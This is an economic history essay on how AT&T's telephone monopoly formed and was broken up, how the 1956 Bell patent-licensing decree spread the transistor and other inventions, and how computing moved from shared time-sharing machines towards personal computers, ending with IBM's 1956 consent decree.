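Competition reduced AT&T's prices and profits, and in 1907 banking interests led by J. P. Morgan's firm took control and installed Vail. He stopped trying to outbuild the independents and began buying them or dividing territory with them. He also dropped AT&T's opposition to regulation. A newspaper article, *Control and Publicity for Public Service Corporations*, reports him as saying that regulation had "come to stay". *The Competitive Years*, a history of the period, quotes him in 1906 privately passing on an adviser's view that the company might get "much less onerous" terms by agreeing early than by resisting. In 1910 Congress put interstate telephone rates under the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal railway regulator, which considered four rate cases over the next 24 years.

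Vail's purchases brought complaints under antitrust law, and in December 1913 AT&T settled with the Justice Department. In the Kingsbury Commitment, named for the AT&T vice president who negotiated it, the company promised to stop buying competing telephone companies, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines.

Mueller calls the Commitment "completely ineffective". It exempted AT&T from connecting exchanges within 50 miles of each other, though about 95 percent of calls went no farther than that. He also found no independent that had used the long-distance connection. Janson and Yoo defend the Commitment by pointing out that Bell bought far fewer lines in the following three years. The Commitment slowed mergers, but it gave subscribers of rival systems no practical way to call each other, so the inconvenience that was turning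 the public towards monopoly continued.

The independents were changing their minds too. By 1915 many had finished building in the places Bell had left unserved and could grow only by competing with it directly, which was expensive. A committee of independents proposed that independent companies and Bell swap territory, and the Justice Department accepted the idea in 1917. Bell's purchases then rose again.

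On 31 July 1918 the federal government took over the telephone system as a war measure. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted public ownership for years and believed as firmly as Vail in a single system. A week after the takeover, he announced that government control would bring about "the coordination and consolidation of competing systems wherever possible". He eventually approved 34 mergers of competing companies.

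Burleson left AT&T's managers in place and guaranteed the company's usual dividend. He raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for installing a telephone, which he cut to $3.50 after the armistice. The system still lost money, and the government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million. By the summer of 1919 customers, unions and state regulators were tired of the experiment, and Congress returned the wires after exactly one year.

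The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 then exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law. The independents had asked for it, telling Congress that some of them might go bankrupt if they could not sell or merge. The bill's author, Senator Graham, said its main purpose was to end the division of subscribers between systems. Most of the remaining big-city rivals had merged by about 1925. Vail's promise, in its original sense, thus took less than twenty years to keep. Bell's market share rose from about 55 percent in 1913 to 80 percent in 1934.

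Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson did more than Vail to bring the monopoly back. The timing gives them some support, because Bell's purchases jumped in 1918 and fell after government control ended. But the purchases look too small to have mattered that much. Janson and Yoo's chart shows that Bell bought fewer than 175,000 lines in every year from 1912 to 1921, and 175,000 is little more than 1 percent of the country's telephones in 1920. Although some lines served several telephones, one year of purchases on that scale cannot explain much of a 25-point rise in market share. Burleson probably hastened mergers that many companies already wanted, but the 1921 law and Bell's own growth more likely explain most of the rise.

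Vail could have had a universal network, in his sense of the word, without owning all of it. State regulators increasingly demanded that he connect his system to those of his rivals, which would have achieved this. He objected that small competitors would share the value of a large network they hadn't built, and that a patchwork of systems would work badly.

Wisconsin banned duplicate telephone systems and required companies to connect. In 1919 its chief regulator, Carl Jackson, told Congress that the state had about a thousand independent operators, adequate equipment and low costs. Jackson may have described the arrangement too favorably, because he objected to federal control, which had taken rate-setting away from the states. But the arrangement did exist, which suggests that a connected network needed at most one supplier in each place rather than one for the whole country.

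The argument that larger companies produce more cheaply is also doubtful for telephones. Nathan Kingsbury, the AT&T vice president, told Congress in 1919 that the cost per customer rose as a city's system grew. He said an operator could reach only about 10,000 lines because "a girl's arm is just so long", so a large city needed several switchboards and expensive cables between them. Government figures for 1916 also show higher operating costs per telephone at larger companies. Janson and Yoo conclude that economies of scale do not explain the monopoly.

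That goes a little too far, because neither Kingsbury's testimony nor the 1916 figures show that two companies could have served the same city as cheaply as one. Kingsbury was asking for higher rates when he testified, and the figures mostly compare large places with small ones.

### Why households got telephones

The claim that AT&T's monopoly existed to put a telephone in every home dates largely from 1975, when the company faced an antitrust suit and new competitors in long distance. It hired Eugene Rostow, who had led a presidential task force on communications, to make its case to Congress. Rostow argued that the Communications Act of 1934 had given the country a monopoly system devoted to universal service.

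Mueller replies that the phrase "universal service" never appears in the Act, and that its House sponsor, Sam Rayburn, said it left existing law essentially unchanged. Mueller dismisses the preamble as boilerplate, perhaps too quickly, since it refers to making service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States". But the Act did not create a subsidy to achieve this or require that a monopoly do it.

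The Census Bureau's table *Selected Communications Media* (2003) shows when households got telephones and how that compares with radios and televisions.

| Year | Households with telephone | With radio | With television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 35.0% | n/a | n/a |
| 1930 | 40.9% | 39% | n/a |
| 1940 | 36.9% | 73% | n/a |
| 1950 | 61.8% | 91% | 9.0% |
| 1960 | 78.3% | 94% | 87.1% |
| 1970 | 90.5% | 99% | 95.3% |

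(Mueller's figures for telephones are somewhat lower, at 30 percent in 1920 and 85 percent in 1970.)

On the traditional account, regulators achieved this by making some customers pay more than their service cost so that others could pay less. One method was to average prices. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, gives the example of a call between two remote towns in Montana priced the same as one between Philadelphia and New York, although busy routes cost far less per call. Another method was to assign long-distance service more of the cost of the wire into the customer's house, which carries both local and long-distance calls. If the wire costs $100 a year, raising the long-distance share from $10 to $25 reduces what local charges have to cover from $90 to $75, and people who make many long-distance calls pay the difference.

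The timing of telephone adoption fits this account poorly. Between 1920 and 1940, the first two decades of consolidated monopoly, the share of households with a telephone rose by only two percentage points. The Depression explains the fall from 41.6 percent in 1929 to 31.3 percent in 1933, but even the prosperous 1920s added less than seven points, and rural service was already shrinking late in that decade. The share then climbed to 54.9 percent by 1947, when regulators first adopted a uniform national method of dividing the costs. According to Mueller, they did not deliberately use that method to hold down household bills until around 1970, when most households already had a telephone.

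Mueller thinks rising incomes explain most of the growth after the war. The spread of television is a rough check on this. Nine percent of households had a television in 1950, and television overtook the telephone in 1957 without a monopoly supplier or a subsidy for buyers. But a television needs no wire to the house and no monthly payment, so its success is weak evidence about families who were very poor or lived far from an exchange.

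About one household in five had no telephone available in 1960, and in Mississippi 55 percent had none, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*. Subsidies may have mattered a good deal to these households, and national averages could easily hide the effect. The Rural Electrification Administration, which had financed farm power lines, began lending to rural telephone companies in 1949.

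Janson and Yoo trace universal service to the post office, which charged the same for a letter to a farm as for one to a city. During federal control, Burleson set standard long-distance rates based on average costs, and in the 1920s the states adopted similar averaging for their own rates. This history of the pricing idea is persuasive, but it doesn't explain how households came to have telephones. Calls between states were only about half a percent of all calls in 1930, so their price can't have persuaded many farmers to subscribe. Burleson introduced his installation charge partly to discourage new subscribers while materials were scarce. Jackson warned that uniform rates for local service could hurt country customers, since he thought city service cost more to provide.

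Mueller therefore has the best explanation for how the telephone reached about a third of households by 1920, and prosperity probably accounts for most of the rest. Politics also contributed. Schiller (2007), in *The hidden history of US public service telecommunications, 1919‐1956*, argues that growing opposition to AT&T's power from the 1930s onwards made wider service a public policy, one that went well beyond what the company's executives wanted. If so, some of the credit that Rostow gave to the monopoly belongs to its opponents.

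### How AT&T lost control

AT&T owned the telephone in the customer's house as well as the wire, and its rules forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied. The Hush-A-Phone company sold a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had regulated interstate service since 1934, upheld AT&T's ban, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1956. The court held that subscribers could use their telephones in any way that benefited them privately without harming the public. AT&T responded by allowing little more than such cups and still forbade electrical connections.

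Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, extended the principle with his Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed sound between it and a two-way radio. It let someone at a remote oil well talk to a person on an ordinary telephone. When AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used it, Carter brought an antitrust suit. The court referred the question to the FCC, which struck down AT&T's whole ban on outside equipment in 1968. AT&T then required this equipment to connect through a protective device, which it supplied for a fee. In the later 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. Customers could then buy their own telephones, answering machines and modems for exchanging data between computers over the line.

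Long distance opened in a similar way. In 1963 MCI, then a tiny company, asked the FCC for permission to sell businesses private microwave links between Chicago and St. Louis. The FCC granted it in 1969. In 1975 MCI launched Execunet, which let customers make ordinary long-distance calls by dialling into MCI's network over their local telephone lines. The FCC ordered MCI to stop, but an appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977.

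The cross-subsidies had made AT&T vulnerable to this kind of entry. Suppose a call cost 15 cents to carry and AT&T charged 25, using the extra 10 to hold down local bills. A rival that did not have to pay for local service could charge 20 and still make a profit. AT&T complained, with some justification, that such a rival might win customers without being more efficient, but this was also an argument for keeping competitors out indefinitely.

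The Justice Department's 1974 antitrust suit went further than either the FCC or MCI had. Every long-distance call had to begin and end at a local exchange, and AT&T owned most of the exchanges. The government accused the company of using them to hold back rivals in long distance and in equipment. AT&T lobbied hard for the "Bell bill", which would have preserved its monopoly, but Congress did not pass it. The case went to trial in 1981, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies. In return, the government agreed to lift the restrictions in a 1956 settlement that had kept AT&T out of unregulated businesses such as computing.

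The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over Bell's local service and had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms, while AT&T kept its long-distance network, its factories and most of its laboratories. Customers gained a real choice of long-distance carrier but usually had no choice of local company, because each regional company inherited a near-monopoly in its territory. Congress did not open local markets nationwide until 1996.

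AT&T's defenders had warned that competition would threaten universal service. Local rates roughly doubled in the decade after 1982, according to Mueller, but the share of households with a telephone rose from 91.8 percent in 1984 to 93.3 percent in 1990 and 94.6 percent in 2000. From 1985 the federal government also helped poor households pay their telephone bills, so these figures do not show how many households would have had telephones without subsidies. They suggest, however, that the government could subsidise telephone service without protecting a national monopoly.

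## How forced licensing spread the transistor and other Bell inventions

Telephone customers also paid for Bell Laboratories, the research company that AT&T set up in 1925. Its scientists invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, and other companies eventually used all three. Defenders of the monopoly often cite this record to argue that a company with a secure income from telephone bills could afford research that competing firms could not, and that the whole economy later shared the results.

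AT&T could count research among the costs covered by its regulated telephone prices. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers. They made up about 1 percent of all the scientists and engineers in the United States, and four of them later won Nobel Prizes in physics. When AT&T founded the laboratory, nobody knew which sciences would prove useful for telephones, and its first head of research planned to cover everything from metallurgy to psychology. AT&T could take that risk because it was so large that almost any discovery might help some part of the business.

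This is good evidence that the monopoly paid for ambitious research, though someone else might have invented the transistor a few years later. But it doesn't show that the monopoly would share what it found. A 1934 investigation reported that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions they covered. AT&T could stop anyone else from developing the inventions it left unused.

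### Teaching other companies to make transistors

A transistor switches or amplifies electric current. Earlier devices did this with vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley built the first working transistor at Bell Labs in 1947, and the company announced it the following summer.

Bell taught other companies to make the transistor, as *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes. Bell invited military engineers and their suppliers to a first meeting in September 1951. In April 1952, over 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them, which included a visit to the Bell System's transistor factory. More than 30 companies then took a licence. Each paid $25,000 in advance, which Bell credited against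 a royalty of 5 percent of the transistors' selling price, so the advance covered royalties on the first $500,000 of sales. Bell cut the royalty to 2 percent in 1953, and the advance then covered royalties on $1.25 million of sales.

Bell also published the course material in two volumes, which engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook". Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, took the course. Sony, then a struggling young company, got a licence and built a pocket radio that sold over 1.5 million units.

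Bell had at least two reasons to be this open. In January 1949 the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit to break up the company, accusing it among other things of refusing to license its patents. Historians think Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for the transistor. Bell's engineers wrote in internal memos about a decade later that they had hoped outsiders would make the transistor cheaper and more reliable, which would benefit Bell.

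The engineers' hope that licensees would share improvements explains much of the teaching at the symposium, because a licensee that could not make transistors would have none to share. It is a weaker explanation for why Bell offered everyone the same terms, which was probably a response to the lawsuit. Bell had usually charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent, with lower rates for companies that had patents to trade, but facing trial for refusing licences gave it an obvious motive to stop bargaining case by case. The memos also date from after the transistor's success, when the decision to share it looked wise.

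### A settlement that left the monopoly intact

The government had wanted to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing company, and split Western Electric into three competitors. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs, which had developed radar during the Second World War, so it objected and helped AT&T get the case frozen during the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office, his attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In June 1954 AT&T submitted a list whose only major item was an offer to license all its patents at reasonable royalties. Early that year, as settlement talks began, AT&T's shares had pulled about 11 percent ahead of the other companies in the Dow Jones index, so investors apparently did not expect the settlement to cost the company much.

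The two sides settled on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both had agreed to. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, free of charge to almost anyone who applied. The exceptions were General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had agreements to exchange patents with Bell. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties for later patents. Gilbert (2019), in *Compulsory Licensing*, notes that anyone who took such a licence had to offer its own relevant patents on similar terms.

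The decree also confined AT&T to telecommunications, but let it keep Western Electric, its long-distance network and its local telephone companies. A congressional committee investigated the settlement and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit" as an antitrust measure. The committee was right about the telephone industry, but most of Bell's patents were useful mainly in other industries.

### Counting the inventions that followed

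A new American patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so the number of times other companies' patents cite an old patent is a rough measure of how much invention has followed from it. Watzinger and colleagues used these citations to estimate the decree's effect.

They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 control patents from other companies that were from the same year and technical class and had the same number of citations before 1949. All the Bell patents dated from before the lawsuit, so Bell could not have altered them in response to it. From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received citations at almost the same rate, which makes it plausible that their rates would have remained similar without the decree.

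From 1955 to 1960, every 100 Bell patents received about 13.5 citations a year from other companies, 17 percent more than the roughly 11.5 they would have received without the decree. If the rest of the 7,820 patents responded in the same way, the decree produced about 940 extra citations. Watzinger and colleagues value the patents that made these extra citations at up to $5.7 billion, but that figure assumes that none of the inventions would have existed without free access to Bell's.

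General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and a fourth company with a similar arrangement did not cite Bell's patents more, and their access to those patents had not changed. If other companies had cited the patents more simply because Bell's fields became fashionable in the mid-1950s, these four should have done so too.

Citations could also have risen without any extra invention. An inventor without a licence might have avoided citing a Bell patent, but had no reason to do so once licences were free. General Electric and the others already had licences, so their unchanged behaviour does not rule this out. Counting all new patents avoids the problem. Other companies' patent applications rose by about 25 percent in narrow technical categories that contained at least one freed Bell patent, relative to similar categories without one. However, this rise began in 1953, three years before the decree,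 so some of it must have had another cause. The transistor licences are an obvious candidate, although the increase remains when computer patents are left out.

Young and small inventors responded most. Watzinger and colleagues defined these as companies or individuals whose first patent was less than ten years old and who had held fewer than ten patents before 1949. This group's citations to Bell patents rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else, and the group accounted for about 70 percent of the total increase. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to license its patents in return for licences to other companies' patents, and new companies had few to offer.

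Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to "really get started". He connected Bell's liberal licensing with the departure of important staff, such as Gordon Teal, who went to Texas Instruments, and Shockley, who started his own company near Stanford. But Watzinger and colleagues found that former Bell inventors and the people who had shared patents with them cited Bell's patents less after the decree. The whole increase in citations came from inventors with no such link. Engineers can learn much from a colleague without sharing a patent, so the people who left Bell may have mattered more than these figures indicate.

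### Why telephone equipment did not benefit

About 42 percent of the freed patents had their main use in telephone and telegraph equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Yet almost none of the extra citations came from that industry. Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, and AT&T still banned outside telephones from its network, so a rival manufacturer could now use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. One witness told Congress that it was a "useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market for the product.

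Watzinger and colleagues found no sign that telephone technology had less left to invent. Citations to Bell's telephone patents followed much the same trend as citations to its other patents, and Bell kept patenting in the field. The more likely explanation is that know-how spread only where its new users could find customers. Makers of measuring instruments, audio equipment and car parts could, and the decree kept AT&T out of their industries. Telephone manufacturers had to wait for later rulings that opened the network to outside equipment.

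These estimates come from the working paper. The published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also titled *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, reaches the same main conclusion, a lasting increase in innovation that occurred only outside telecommunications. But the working paper dated the rise in citations from 1955 and attributed the early start to news of the settlement talks. In the published version, citations diverge in 1956, the year of the decree, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), which also gives a slightly higher maximum value of $5.8 billion. Nagler and colleagues later repeated the published analysis without the transistor patents, counting the effect from 1956. Their estimate also works out at about 17 percent, so the result does not depend on the 1955 starting date or the transistor patents.

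### Free patents and taught know-how

The transistor licences of 1952 had a much larger effect than the decree. Nagler and colleagues matched 72 transistor patents with similar patents from other companies, as in the study of the decree. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1952, after which the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135 percent of the control patents' average. Citations also rose in technical fields far from the transistor's own, whereas the decree's effect on ordinary Bell patents was almost entirely within each patent's own field.

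The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The 2017 working paper put it at 52 percent, using a larger group of patents that included work by the transistor team's co-inventors. A fair comparison is also hard to find, since hardly any other patent of the time was as important. Nagler and colleagues therefore ran a second test that did not need matched patents, comparing citations to the same transistor patents from inside and outside telecommunications. They again found a large increase outside. They cannot tell whether the licences led to more inventions or only to earlier ones. Even if the inventions only came earlier, people would have benefited from getting pocket radios and cheap computers sooner.

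The licences allowed companies to use Bell's inventions, and the symposia and books taught them how. In an early version of their study, Schnitzer, Nagler and Watzinger credited the standardised licences for the transistor's spread. In the version published in the Journal of Industrial Economics (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2022), they give important roles to both the licences and the symposia.

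The price of a licence seems to have mattered least. The 1956 decree cut the royalty on existing transistor patents from 2 percent to nothing, but citations to them did not rise any further. This helps to explain the decree's effect on Bell's other patents, for which it removed both the royalty and the need to bargain with Bell. The bargaining was probably the greater obstacle for a small company.

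The value of the teaching is harder to estimate. Companies that had sent someone to a symposium increased their citations by about six times the control average for that group, while other companies roughly doubled theirs. But Bell chose some of the guests and others chose to come, and companies already keen on transistors were the most likely to attend. The companies that stayed away still produced two-thirds of the extra citations, because there were far more of them. Nagler and colleagues rightly conclude that attendance was not necessary, but these companies could buy the cookbook and did not have to work everything out from the patents.

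Two other comparisons suggest that teaching helped. After 1956, foreign companies could also use Bell's patents free of charge, but Bell did not have to give them technical assistance. Their citations rose less than those of American companies, though foreign companies may have differed in other ways too. The second comparison is with the First World War, when the United States seized German-owned patents and let American firms use them. Gilbert reports that Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found a 20 percent increase in American patenting in the affected fields, which took several years to reach its full size. The response to the transistor licences began within about a year of the symposium. Chemistry in 1919 and electronics in 1952 are very different, but one would expect a delay when firms receive patents without being taught how to use the technology.

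This limits what a court can achieve. A court can order a company to license its patents and check that the company complies. An order to teach competitors is much harder to enforce, and Gilbert warns that it can lead to long disputes over how much help is enough and who pays for it. Bell taught its licensees while it was trying to look cooperative and hoped to learn from them, and few courts could count on a company having those motives.

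### Whether Bell kept inventing

Bell's later record gives little support to the usual objection to forced licensing, that companies will invent less if they expect to lose their patents. After the decree, Bell built less on its own freed patents, citing them about 0.6 fewer times a year for every 100 patents, but other companies cited them 2 more times. Bell's total patenting was only slightly lower than if it had kept pace with other established companies in the same fields. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. But its research shifted towards telecommunications, the only business AT&T could still enter.

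Bell was unusual, though, because regulators guaranteed it a return on its telephone investment whatever happened to its patents. The decree also let it charge royalties on new patents, so it lost income from past inventions but kept most of its reasons to make more. A company that depended on selling its inventions might have cut back its research substantially.

Gilbert collects evidence on firms without Bell's protection. Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser found that German firms produced 30 percent more patents after the wartime seizures and spent more on research. Colleen Chien found no significant fall in patenting in five of six mergers where the authorities had required licensing. In an earlier study, F. M. Scherer found that firms under licensing orders filed fewer patents but did not reduce their research spending. His result suggests that patent counts can be a misleading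 measure of invention, because a firm that has to share its patents has less reason to apply for them even if it does as much research as before.

All these cases were exceptional, and most firms had no reason to expect the same treatment. Gilbert thinks forced licensing is an underrated remedy but would still strongly oppose its widespread use, since frequent orders would give inventors good reason to expect more of them. AT&T's researchers made most of the freed inventions before the government sued, when they could hardly have known that the company would have to give them away.

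## From shared central computers to personal machines

The transistor made computers faster and more reliable, but for many years it did not make them cheap enough for most organisations or households to own. In 1964 Dartmouth College in New Hampshire installed a General Electric computer priced at $800,000 with its software, according to the college's *The 1960s*. Universities and companies usually ran one central machine. Users handed in programs on punched cards, operators ran them in batches, and users came back later for the results.

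The expense explains why there were few computers. The argument for making them large came from Herbert Grosch, an early computer specialist, who claimed that a big machine did far more work per dollar than a small one. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes the 1953 paper in which he made the claim. By his figures, one multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a large computer could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Grosch's law, as it became known, is that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost:

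P = kC²

Here P is the number of calculations per second, C is the cost of the machine and k is a constant for computers of the same period. A machine that costs ten times as much is a hundred times as fast, so each calculation costs a tenth as much.

Suppose two sites can each afford a computer with a power of 1. Separately, they would have a total power of 2. If they pool their budgets and buy one machine at twice the price, it has a power of 2² = 4, so each site gets twice as much computing for its money. Ten sites would have 100 by pooling and 10 by buying separately. Unlike the saving from spreading a fixed cost, this saving keeps growing with the number of buyers, so the cheapest arrangement would be a single computer for the whole country.

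Grosch had little evidence for this. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he recalled plotting a few points on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, including some for log tables and desk calculators. His prices for one-off machines were "the wildest kind of guesswork". He said the line then fitted for decades partly because the industry used it to set prices. Customers who pooled their money still got more computing for it, but prices set this way are poor evidence that large machines cost less to build for their power.

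Later researchers could test Grosch's law only against prices, because they lacked reliable figures for what these machines cost to build. Kenneth Knight's data on computers from 1953 to 1961 gave a result close to Grosch's when he assumed the same relationship in every year, but the individual years fit less well, according to The Shape of Code. In 1979, *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* found two separate markets, with predictable prices for large general-purpose machines and unpredictable ones for small business computers. It concluded that Grosch's law was too simple to be meaningful.

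Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law still seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power, but not between such groups. For example, a $500,000 mainframe might have a power of 25 and a $1 million mainframe 100, while a $50,000 minicomputer might have 5 and a $100,000 minicomputer 20. Within each group, doubling the price quadruples the power, as Grosch predicted. But ten of the larger minicomputers cost the same as the larger mainframe and have twice its power.

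In *Economies of scale in computing*, Mendelson (1987) found constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money bought about twice the power, so pooling would gain nothing. *Computer hardware performance* also found no economies of scale among mainframes and the largest minicomputers between 1981 and 1985. These results conflict with Ein-Dor's for machines of the same class, but on either account a buyer in the 1980s could no longer assume that one large computer was cheaper than several small ones. It's hard to tell when this changed, because the public data after Knight's are sparse.

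### Time-sharing and the computer utility

A large computer is wasted on one person at a keyboard, because it sits idle while the person thinks. In time-sharing, the computer works on each user's task for a fraction of a second and then moves on to the next, so quickly that each user seems to have a private machine. If 30 users each need half a second of processing every 30 seconds, they keep the computer busy only half the time.

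John McCarthy, a computer scientist at MIT, had wanted such a system since about 1955. In a 1961 speech quoted in *The Cloud Imperative* (Garfinkel, 2011), he suggested that computing might one day be "organized as a public utility just as the telephone system is". Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used, and some would sell services to others.

His colleague Fernando Corbató led the team that demonstrated a time-sharing system in November 1961. By 1963 it was a stable, large-scale service, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011). *The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) describes about 180 terminals in MIT's offices and laboratories and in some users' homes, which could dial into either of two IBM computers. Each computer could serve up to 30 people at once. Time magazine reported that MIT's time-sharing project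 had some 400 users. More than half of the system's 100 or so standard commands began as programs that users had written for themselves.

Early time-sharing depended on support from IBM and the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, rather than on customers' fees. McCarthy (1983), in *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing*, recalled that IBM contributed over a million dollars' worth of equipment, and that regular service had to wait until ARPA paid for another computer. When MIT's president proposed a survey to find out whether users wanted time-sharing, McCarthy thought it was like asking ditch diggers whether they needed steam shovels. By 1967 ARPA was spending more than $12 million a year on over a dozen time-sharing projects, according to History of Computer Communications.

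Sharing was also less of a bargain than Grosch's law suggests. Fano reports that the special equipment made a time-sharing installation about 50 percent more expensive than an ordinary one. Two sites that pooled their budgets could therefore afford a machine that would ordinarily cost 2/1.5 = 1.33 budgets, with a power of 1.33² = 1.78, less than the total of 2 they would get by buying separately. Ten sites would do far better by pooling, with a power of 44 instead of 10. Even if Grosch's law held, time-sharing needed a large group of users to provide more computing power than separate machines, though it also gave them answers in seconds.

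Martin Greenberger, a management professor at MIT, expected such groups to become an industry. In *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964), he estimated that the United States had more than 20,000 computers and predicted that "information utilities" would reach homes, offices and classrooms. He compared them with electric companies, which also needed enough equipment for the busiest hour. A computer utility could use existing telephone lines, which weakened the case for a monopoly. But it would also need an enormous supervisory program that might not work on any other machine, and Greenberger thought a regulated monopoly might be justified to avoid the waste of several companies each writing their own. If the industry remained private, he expected one or two giant firms to dominate it.

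Fano was less sure. He pointed out that competing utilities could connect their computers and look like a single network to their customers, just as banks accept each other's cheques. AT&T had resisted this alternative to single ownership for telephones half a century earlier.

### An open system at Dartmouth

Dartmouth came closest to making computing generally available, at least to its own students. According to Dartmouth Library's *The People Behind the Computer*, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz wanted a computer to be as accessible to an undergraduate as a library with open shelves. They and their students used a $500,000 grant from the National Science Foundation to build a time-sharing system, which first ran in May 1964 and initially failed every five minutes on average.

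Kemeny and Kurtz had also designed a programming language, BASIC, which a typical student could learn in two hours. They trained more than 85 percent of the freshman class in the time-sharing system's first year. By 1971, nine in ten of the college's roughly 3,000 undergraduates used the system, according to Datamation's *Dartmouth's Time-Sharing System Captures College, Creates Confidence* (1971), and 15 other colleges and 35 secondary schools had connected to it. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Time-Sharing Punch Cards* (2014) reports that the system served 300 people at once at its peak.

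Dartmouth had only one central machine, but know-how spread from it more freely than from most commercial systems. Undergraduates did most of the programming that kept the system running. Kemeny and Kurtz let others copy BASIC or write their own versions, according to Dartmouth Library's *The DTSS at Dartmouth (and Beyond)*, and General Electric used Dartmouth's work to build a commercial time-sharing service. However, the system depended on a federal grant and a manufacturer's help, and Kemeny was "horrified" in 1971 that so few other colleges had followed Dartmouth's example.

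### What the utility's supporters got right and wrong

The forecasters were best at predicting what people would do with computers. Greenberger described several uses that became ordinary, including shopping from a home terminal, cards that let a shop check a customer's credit instantly, and stock exchanges without human specialists. *Mass Personal Computing Requires Communications and Data Bases* (McCarthy, 1978) lists others that also became ordinary, including booking airline tickets, paying bills electronically, searching the news and sending messages to other home computers.

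Kemeny and McCarthy were less accurate in predicting where computing would happen. Kemeny did not expect minicomputers to enter homes in significant numbers, because he thought they could not offer a simple language or large collections of data. He expected people to use terminals connected to a distant machine, but thought terminals would not be as common as televisions until 1990. McCarthy wrote in 1978 that a personal computer without a network connection would "remain a toy" unless its owner did a lot of writing. But within a few years, small businesses were buying personal computers to run spreadsheets. McCarthy's prediction was more accurate for households, many of which found little use for a computer until it could reach the internet.

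The expected monopoly did not arrive either. Kemeny told Datamation that too many companies had rushed into commercial time-sharing and cut their prices until practically none made money. Price wars among electric companies had usually ended in mergers, but computers became cheap enough for users to own, an option most early electricity customers lacked. Utility-style computing later returned as the cloud, in which a few large companies rent out computing from their data centres, but by then most customers also had their own computers.

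### How the designs escaped

The basic design of the modern computer spread long before ordinary people could afford one. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a draft report on the EDVAC, a computer that the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School was planning for the US Army. In it he explained how a computer could keep its program in the same memory as its data, so users could change the program without rewiring the machine. Herman Goldstine, the Army's officer on the project, sent copies to colleagues, and the report soon reached other researchers in the United States and Britain.

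J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the engineers who had led the work, had hoped to patent its ideas. In 1947 Army lawyers concluded that the report counted as publication and that it was too late to patent what it disclosed. The release was unplanned. It happened because one man circulated a draft, and it upset Eckert and Mauchly, who had the best claim to the ideas.

The Moore School also taught computer design in an eight-week course in the summer of 1946 for a few dozen invited scientists and engineers. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University attended only the last part. He then built the EDSAC at Cambridge, which ran its first program in May 1949, well before the EDVAC went into regular use. As with Bell's transistor symposium a few years later, outsiders received both a written design and some teaching and quickly put them to use, though they still needed a university or government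 to pay for the machine.

Eckert and Mauchly applied for a patent on the ENIAC, their earlier computer, in 1947 and received it in 1964. By then it belonged to the manufacturer Sperry Rand, which wanted royalties from the rest of the industry. Honeywell refused to pay, and in 1973 a federal judge declared the patent invalid. He found that the inventors had disclosed and used the machine too long before applying, and that they had drawn on earlier work by the physicist John Atanasoff. The patent would otherwise have lasted until 1981, several years into the era of home computers. A modest royalty would probably not have stopped those machines, but after the ruling new companies could make them without Sperry Rand's permission.

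### IBM under court order

IBM was the dominant maker of punched-card machines and would only lease them, so no second-hand market could develop. The Justice Department sued in 1952, and IBM agreed to a consent decree that a court entered on 25 January 1956, a day after AT&T's. The complaint had not accused IBM of any violation in computers, but the two sides extended the decree to cover them, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum In Support Of Joint Motion* (1996) explains.

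The U.S. District Court's 1956 decree in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* required IBM to sell its machines as well as lease them, on terms no worse for buyers than for lessees. IBM had to supply parts and manuals to owners, train independent repairers for a time, and let customers attach other companies' equipment. It also had to license its existing patents, and any it acquired in the next five years, to anyone who asked. IBM could charge reasonable royalties on computer patents, while Bell had to license its existing patents for free.

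The decree also ordered IBM to share manufacturing information at cost for five years, but only for punched-card equipment. For the newer technology, IBM only had to license its patents. It could sell computing as a service only through a separate company with its own staff and a different name, which would have made it harder for IBM to become the kind of utility Greenberger imagined.

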